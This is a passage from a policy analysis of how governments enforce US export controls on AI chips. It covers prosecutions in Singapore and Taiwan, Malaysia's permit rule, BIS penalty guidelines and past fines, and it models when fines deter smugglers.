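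In July 2026 prosecutors in the case charged four companies and added money laundering charges against individuals. Police also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million). *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that Wei faces 11 charges and allegedly used more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds to buy a house.

On 13 November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers that two other companies had bought from Aperia International in 41 transactions. At $250,000 each, those servers would be worth about $230 million, nearly half the value of the machines that allegedly reached China in spring 2025 in the Super Micro case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) lists five people and six companies as charged, and reports no verdict 21 months after the first charges.

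The fraud charges have a practical advantage, because prosecutors have to show that the statement about the end user was false, not that any server reached China. If Aperia resold the servers, records in Singapore may be enough to show that it was false.

### Why the Megaspeed inquiry stalled

Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed was harder because the suspected false declarations concerned where the servers went after Malaysia. Police needed records from the countries at both ends of the route. In July 2025 they asked American officials to help them get information from Super Micro, and from September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, police had received limited information or assistance by November 2026.

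In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information, barred her from returning and gave back her passport. She left the same day, three weeks before American prosecutors unsealed the first Super Micro indictment. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the inquiry began.

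American investigators may have had good reason not to share Super Micro's records, since doing so could have exposed their own case against its co-founder. Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Even so, the US government can't easily complain about weak enforcement in Singapore while leaving requests from Singapore's police largely unanswered.

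### What Singapore gains by helping

Cooperation improved quickly after BIS announced in November 2026 that chips going to Singapore would need a licence. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies use AI chips there (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). A week later he said the two governments were working on a mechanism to help enforce the American controls (The Star, 2026, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). An earlier agreement between the Singapore Police Force and the FBI covers scams, cyber-enabled fraud and money laundering, but not export controls (Singapore Police Force, 2026).

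In return, Singapore wants reliable access to American technology, which the two governments have agreed to pursue (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). The direct cost of the new licences may be modest, since Lawrence Wong said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore only pass through (CNA, *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*, 2026). Singapore's reputation matters more, because thousands of foreign companies use the country as a base. But many of those companies are Chinese, and China is Singapore's largest trading partner, so the government has reason to present each prosecution as a matter of Singaporean law.

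### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin, or moving them through the country, needed a permit under Malaysian law. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item that it knows or reasonably suspects will be misused. The ministry said the rule would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to Malaysia's list of strategic goods.

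The announcement followed American pressure. In March 2025 the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips arriving there.

A smuggler is unlikely to give 30 days' notice. The rule is useful mainly because failing to give it can be an offence in Malaysia, so local prosecutors don't need to find a supplier who was deceived. For shipments that companies declare, 30 days is long enough to inspect the goods. The spring 2025 shipments in the Super Micro case allegedly took only about three weeks.

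There is no well-known prosecution under the permit rule, so it is unclear how Malaysian courts would apply it. The rule covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, so a Chinese company that uses chips in a Malaysian data centre would not need a permit. The company may still fall under the American remote-access rule.

BIS still added Malaysia to its licensing list in November 2026, so it evidently didn't think the country's rule was enough. If Malaysia began bringing cases, it could argue more strongly for easier access to the chips its data-centre industry needs. But strict enforcement could drive away some of that industry's Chinese customers, and the government also wants Huawei's help with its national AI project. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that included promises to cooperate on export controls, but these don't by themselves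 make it a crime in Malaysia to break American rules.

### Taiwan's 2026 investigation

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. The defendants include an Nvidia manager and two former Super Micro employees. Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China, most of them through Indonesia, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). At eight chips per server, that would be 592. Customs officers stopped the other 56 servers, which the exporters had declared as bound for Japan.

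Breaking American chip controls is not itself a crime under Taiwanese law, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*. Stan (2026) reports in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* that prosecutors instead accused eight of the nine defendants of breach of trust and document forgery, and charged the ninth over money allegedly taken from a distributor. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts only eight, presumably because it leaves out the ninth.

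Breach of trust means harming someone whose affairs you are supposed to look after, such as an employer. It fits this case because the defendants allegedly defeated their own companies' checks. According to the prosecutors' document, staff had to visit any customer buying more than eight high-end AI servers. Mills reports that the group allegedly faked an audit of a data centre. Some defendants also set up a company in Japan that helped move exactly eight servers, the most a customer could buy without requiring a visit, though this may be a coincidence.

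Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants, including the Nvidia manager, who they say authorised the release of the chips. Super Micro says its cooperation with Taiwan's authorities led to the arrests of its former employees. Singapore's police describe the company as much less helpful.

Taiwan has strong reasons to help. It depends on the United States for weapons and political support, and its chip industry depends on American equipment and customers. Unlike Singapore and Malaysia, it is not one of the five places BIS added to its licensing list in November. It also has less goodwill in Beijing to lose, because China claims the island as its territory. The main risk is that more cases like this could make Taiwan's server industry look careless and bring stricter American checks on its exports. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are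 being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Congress has provided for an American export control officer in Taiwan. This should make it easier to exchange records.

### Where local law falls short

| Place | Charges under local law | What prosecutors have not charged |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Fraud, fraudulent trading and money laundering | Breach of American export controls; any offence by Megaspeed |
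| Malaysia | No well-known case under the permit rule | Breach of American export controls |
| Taiwan | Breach of trust and forgery; separate charges over a distributor's funds | Breach of American export controls |

The cases in Singapore and Taiwan depend on dishonesty towards a supplier or employer. Local prosecutors can therefore punish many smugglers, but they may have nothing to charge when the parties to a deal are honest with each other and conceal it only from the American government. A customer has not deceived a supplier that knows the servers will go to China, and staff have not betrayed their employer if the company's owners approved the sale. A Singaporean cloud company that openly rents thousands of chips to a Beijing firm may also break the American remote-access rule without defrauding anyone.

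C4ADS concludes that China has exploited gaps in coordination between jurisdictions. More permit rules like Malaysia's would close some of these gaps if governments enforced them.

### Security terms in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia already needed American licences for advanced chips, so Washington could ask for security commitments before any shipped. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the official summary, the Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent American technology from being diverted. The governments did not publish detailed chip-security terms with the announcement.

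In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved large chip sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that both meet strict security and reporting requirements. It again gave few details, so outsiders can't tell whether inspectors may visit without notice or what happens if chips go missing. Washington could now seek similar terms from Singapore and Malaysia in return for licences. Publishing the terms would let other buyers see what they have to do to qualify.

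### Chinese customs and Nvidia's chips

China has also stopped Nvidia chips at its border, but for its own reasons. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs had sent teams to major ports to check chip shipments. They first looked for the H20 and other models made for the Chinese market, because Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips instead. They later widened the checks to smuggled chips under American controls. Until then, officials had rarely interfered with advanced chips if the importer paid the duty.

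In January 2026, the same week that BIS opened the way to licensing H200 sales to China, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let the chips in. Beijing relaxed the restriction in August.

These checks can make smuggling riskier, but the United States can't rely on them. Beijing can relax them whenever it wants more computing power. The Chinese universities in C4ADS's records were still buying restricted chips three months after the customs campaign became public. The campaign may also make smuggling harder to measure. Importers who once declared servers from Malaysia truthfully now have a reason to hide them from Chinese officials as well, so the gap between the two countries' trade records could shrink even if just as many chips get through.

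## What happens to those who break the rules?

Prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan can punish lies told in a chip deal, but the penalties for breaking the chip rules come from American law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil penalty for each violation of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation to $374,474 by 2025, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $250,000 AI server, the limit is $500,000. The fixed sum matters mainly for cheap parts, since the seller of a $5,000 component could be fined about 75 times its price.

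BIS doesn't have to show in a civil case that the company meant to break the law, but a criminal case requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully. Each criminal violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors often add a smuggling charge, which carries up to 10 years.

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from exporting or receiving anything subject to the EAR. After a conviction, the ban can last up to 10 years. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* records 29 denial orders against convicted parties. The best-known order was against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks because it could no longer buy American parts, and it agreed to pay $1 billion to get the ban lifted. A server builder that depends on Nvidia would be just as vulnerable to a denial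 order.

### Credit for reporting a violation

BIS publishes guidelines on civil penalties as a supplement to the EAR. The table shows the starting penalties as revised in September 2024. Officials then adjust the figure for factors such as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance programme.

| Type of case | Company reported the violation itself | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to half the transaction value | Up to the full transaction value |
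| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

Reporting a violation halves the starting point for the fine. Based on the fine alone, a company would gain from reporting itself only if it thought BIS had a better than even chance of finding out anyway. Companies have more reason to report than that, because BIS counts a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation against them, and prosecutors may be more lenient with those that come forward. When Bosch reported its sales to Huawei, the Justice Department declined to bring charges, citing the disclosure and the company's cooperation, according to Miller & Chevalier.

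A smuggler can't use this route, because reporting the deal would mean confessing to a crime. The discount is meant for companies that discover a mistake or a dishonest employee.

### What companies heard in May 2025

In its guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned users of "substantial criminal and administrative penalties", including prison, fines and loss of export privileges. It didn't say which of these a first-time buyer should expect, or whether a company that rents one server would face a lighter penalty than one that builds a data centre.

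The general guidelines are of limited help here because they start from the value of a transaction. For a sale, that value is the price. For the use of a chip over several years, BIS could take the purchase price, or it could treat each repair and software update as a separate violation. A company can't tell from the guidance which method BIS would choose.

Until BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, violations of its worldwide licence requirement were also legally subject to full penalties, but BIS had promised not to enforce the requirement and imposed none. A company that relied on that promise was probably safe, though officials generally have five years to bring a civil case, and a later administration might have taken a different view.

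Neither the May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers nor the November 2026 remote-access rule set a scale of penalties for particular kinds of conduct. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. BIS did answer 35,516 phone and email enquiries from exporters in fiscal year 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before, but those answers were private and so didn't help other companies.

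### Should the penalties be more predictable?

There are reasonable arguments for not fixing penalties in advance. The same prohibition can cover a trading company that knowingly supplies a weapons laboratory and a hospital that bought the wrong server, so a fixed penalty would be too lenient for the first or too harsh for the second. Companies that know the fine in advance may also treat it as a cost of doing business. Uncertainty can also deter those whom BIS would struggle to punish, such as a foreign bank asked to finance an Ascend project.

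Uncertainty most strongly deters companies that were already careful. They may turn away lawful customers in Malaysia or India, while smugglers who expect never to be caught ignore the size of the penalty.

Past penalties vary too widely to help companies decide how many compliance staff to hire. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, or 27 percent of the value of the goods, for selling about $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei without a licence. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay 200 percent of the value of its goods. A distributor that overlooks the warning signs on a $10 million order could expect a penalty of $2.7 million or $20 million, depending on which case BIS considers more similar.

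BIS could show companies what it regards as serious, without giving up much discretion, by publishing a few worked examples for AI chips: a seller that made reasonable checks and was deceived, one that ignored a listed red flag, and one that helped with the false paperwork. Companies need that guidance, though they don't need to know how likely BIS is to catch them. Smugglers would learn little from the examples that they couldn't already guess.

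### Fines for tools and software

BIS reports that civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, and that criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million. In March 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "dramatic" increase in enforcement, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Government Signals Intent to Increase Enforcement of U.S. Export Controls* (2025).

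A few large cases account for most of this money. The chip-design software company Cadence paid BIS $95 million, or 88 percent of the civil total for 2025. Gerut counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the 12 months to May 2026. Cadence's combined civil and criminal bill of $140 million and Applied Materials' $252 million make up 93 percent of that.

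Applied Materials shipped chipmaking machines through South Korea to SMIC, China's leading foundry, after BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. The goods were worth about $126 million, and BIS fined the company twice that amount, the most the law allows. In an interview with the research company Kharon (2026), export lawyer Fisher-Owens read the penalty as a sign that BIS will seek the maximum where it sees no real mitigation, partly because it thinks big companies ignore small fines. Applied had feared that waiting for a licence would put $1 billion of business a year at risk, so even the maximum fine equalled only about three months of those sales.

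In addition to the fine, Applied accepted two annual audits and continued staff training as part of its settlement, according to *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026). The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company.

The German engineering company Exyte paid far less. Its Shanghai subsidiary had caused the transfer of more than 800 items, such as flowmeters and pressure sensors, to a SMIC factory in Beijing. Exyte reported the violations itself and paid $1.5 million, when the legal maximum was over $5 million. Bosch, which had also come forward, paid half the value of the sales in question, based on the figures in Morales (2026), *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*.

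| Company | Goods | Value of goods | Civil penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Exyte, 2026 | Equipment for a chip factory | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking machines | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch, 2026 | Sensors and automotive software | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

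The Cadence case matters most for sellers of AI chips because the settlement did not depend on actual knowledge alone, as Carlson points out in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025). BIS could use the same approach against a distributor that sold servers to an obvious front company.

### Penalties over AI chips

As of early December 2026, no chip manufacturer, major distributor or cloud company is known to have paid a fine for diverted AI chips. Prosecutors have charged neither Nvidia nor Super Micro. Megaspeed has lost access to American goods through the Entity List but has not been fined. TSMC may still have to pay up to $1 billion over parts it made for Huawei, but that case concerns manufacturing, not the resale of finished chips.

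This could mean that the large companies did nothing unlawful, or that officials can't prove what they knew. It is also early, since most export investigations take years to develop, according to David Rybicki, a defence lawyer quoted by Gerut. BIS charged Applied Materials over shipments routed through Korea, the last of them in June 2022, and the company settled 44 months later. At that pace, a fine over servers that reached China in May 2025 would come around January 2029.

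Small companies and individuals have fared worse. Hao Global, the Texas company in Operation Gatekeeper, pleaded guilty and faces a fine of up to twice its gross gain, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, faces up to 10 years in prison for smuggling and another five on the export charge, but may get a shorter sentence because he agreed to cooperate (Covering Katy). According to his plea agreement, he could also lose his American citizenship and be deported (CyberScoop).

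Other defendants have pleaded guilty since. A Chinese national living in Southern California did so in January 2026 over chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). On 8 December, Axelbank (2026) reported a guilty plea in the case of the sham Florida estate agency (*Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*). Prosecutors in that case had also charged the owner of a company that supplied the chips, which should worry suppliers more than the agency's fate, though the charge alone doesn't show that he knew where the chips were going.

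Prison terms are harder to find. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions judgments and guilty pleas among 14 defendants but gives no sentences. Willy Sun, the broker in the Super Micro case, is under home detention in New York and must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. The court will not sentence him until September 2027.

BIS investigations led to 65 convictions and 2,668 months of prison in fiscal year 2025, an average of 41 months. These figures are a poor guide to the sentence an AI chip smuggler can expect, because they include people who trafficked drugs or sent guns to Mexico. One of the longest terms, 16 years, went to a defendant in a case about aircraft and cocaine, while a man who shipped toxins and chemicals to China got probation.

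### When does a fine deter?

Suppose a reseller buys AI servers for $5 million and sells them in China for $10 million. That is the top of the reported range for black-market prices, and it makes the profit half of the sale value. If BIS fines the reseller twice the sale value, and *p* is the chance of that happening, then:

expected gain = $5 million − *p* × $20 million

The gain disappears when *p* reaches 25 percent. A seller who weighs only money therefore has reason to stop when the chance of a fine exceeds one in four. More generally, the sale stops paying when:

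*p* = profit ÷ penalty

The threshold depends heavily on the profit. If the servers sell for 1.5 times what they cost, profit is a third of the sale value and the threshold falls to 17 percent. A distributor earning an ordinary 5 percent margin on a suspicious order has reason to refuse it at only 2.5 percent. The same fine therefore deters careless distributors far better than professional smugglers. Greg Thomas, whose firm monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that for smugglers "the money is just too good".

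Better enforcement may even raise smugglers' profits by making chips scarcer in China. If the price rose to three times the cost, the threshold would climb to 33 percent.

Nobody knows the real chance of a fine. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of about a quarter, which happens to match the threshold in the first example, but detection doesn't always lead to a fine. If half of the detected deals led to one, the chance would be about 12 percent, and smuggling would still pay. BIS also lets many companies off with a warning. In fiscal year 2025 it sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 civil cases, though the letters covered all kinds of goods and many of the violations were presumably minor.

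#### Prison, lost business and shell companies

The next table uses the same $10 million sale and $5 million profit but varies what the seller stands to lose. For the delayed fine, the seller is assumed to be able to earn 10 percent a year on the money before paying.

| What happens to a seller who is caught | Loss | Chance at which the sale stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of twice the sale value | $20 million | 25% |
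| The same fine, four years later | $13.7 million in today's money | 37% |
| Fine and forfeiture of the sale price | $30 million | 17% |
| Fine and a prison term the seller would pay $20 million to avoid | $40 million | 13% |
| Fine and the loss of $80 million in future lawful profit | $100 million | 5% |
| Fine on a shell company with $500,000 left | $0.5 million | None |

The threat of prison matters most for people who don't pay the fine themselves. A sales manager may earn a $100,000 commission on a diverted order while the employer bears the financial risk. If the manager would give up $2 million to avoid prison, a 5 percent chance of conviction offsets the commission. The threat is much weaker for people beyond the reach of American courts, like the two fugitives in the Super Micro case.

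The threat of losing future business strongly deters established companies. A large distributor could lose its supply of Nvidia chips or its export privileges, and either could cost more than the fine. Someone who sets up a company for one deal has no future business to lose. Nvidia's refusal to service diverted systems does little to deter such sellers, because it affects the buyer in China after the seller has been paid.

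Shell companies are the hardest to deter. A fine can deter only if the government can collect more than the seller gained. If the owner has already moved a $5 million profit abroad, it makes no difference whether the company is fined $20 million or $200 million. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, as saying that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources". CSIS notes that pending bills could raise fines further. That would double or triple the risk for a company like Applied Materials but would not deter a shell company with no assets.

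Prosecutors can also charge the owner of a shell company personally, and they can seize goods and money before either leaves the country, as they did in Operation Gatekeeper. Seizing servers before delivery keeps them from the buyer in China, which a later fine cannot do.

A shell company still needs a supplier, and the supplier usually has assets that can be used to pay a fine. Suppose officials detect a quarter of diversions and can prove in a tenth of those that the supplier had reason to know. The supplier then has a 2.5 percent chance of being fined. If the fine is twice the value of the sale, a seller with a 5 percent margin would break even on average. Distributors have no example of such a fine so far, so they have no precedent to suggest that the chance is even that high.
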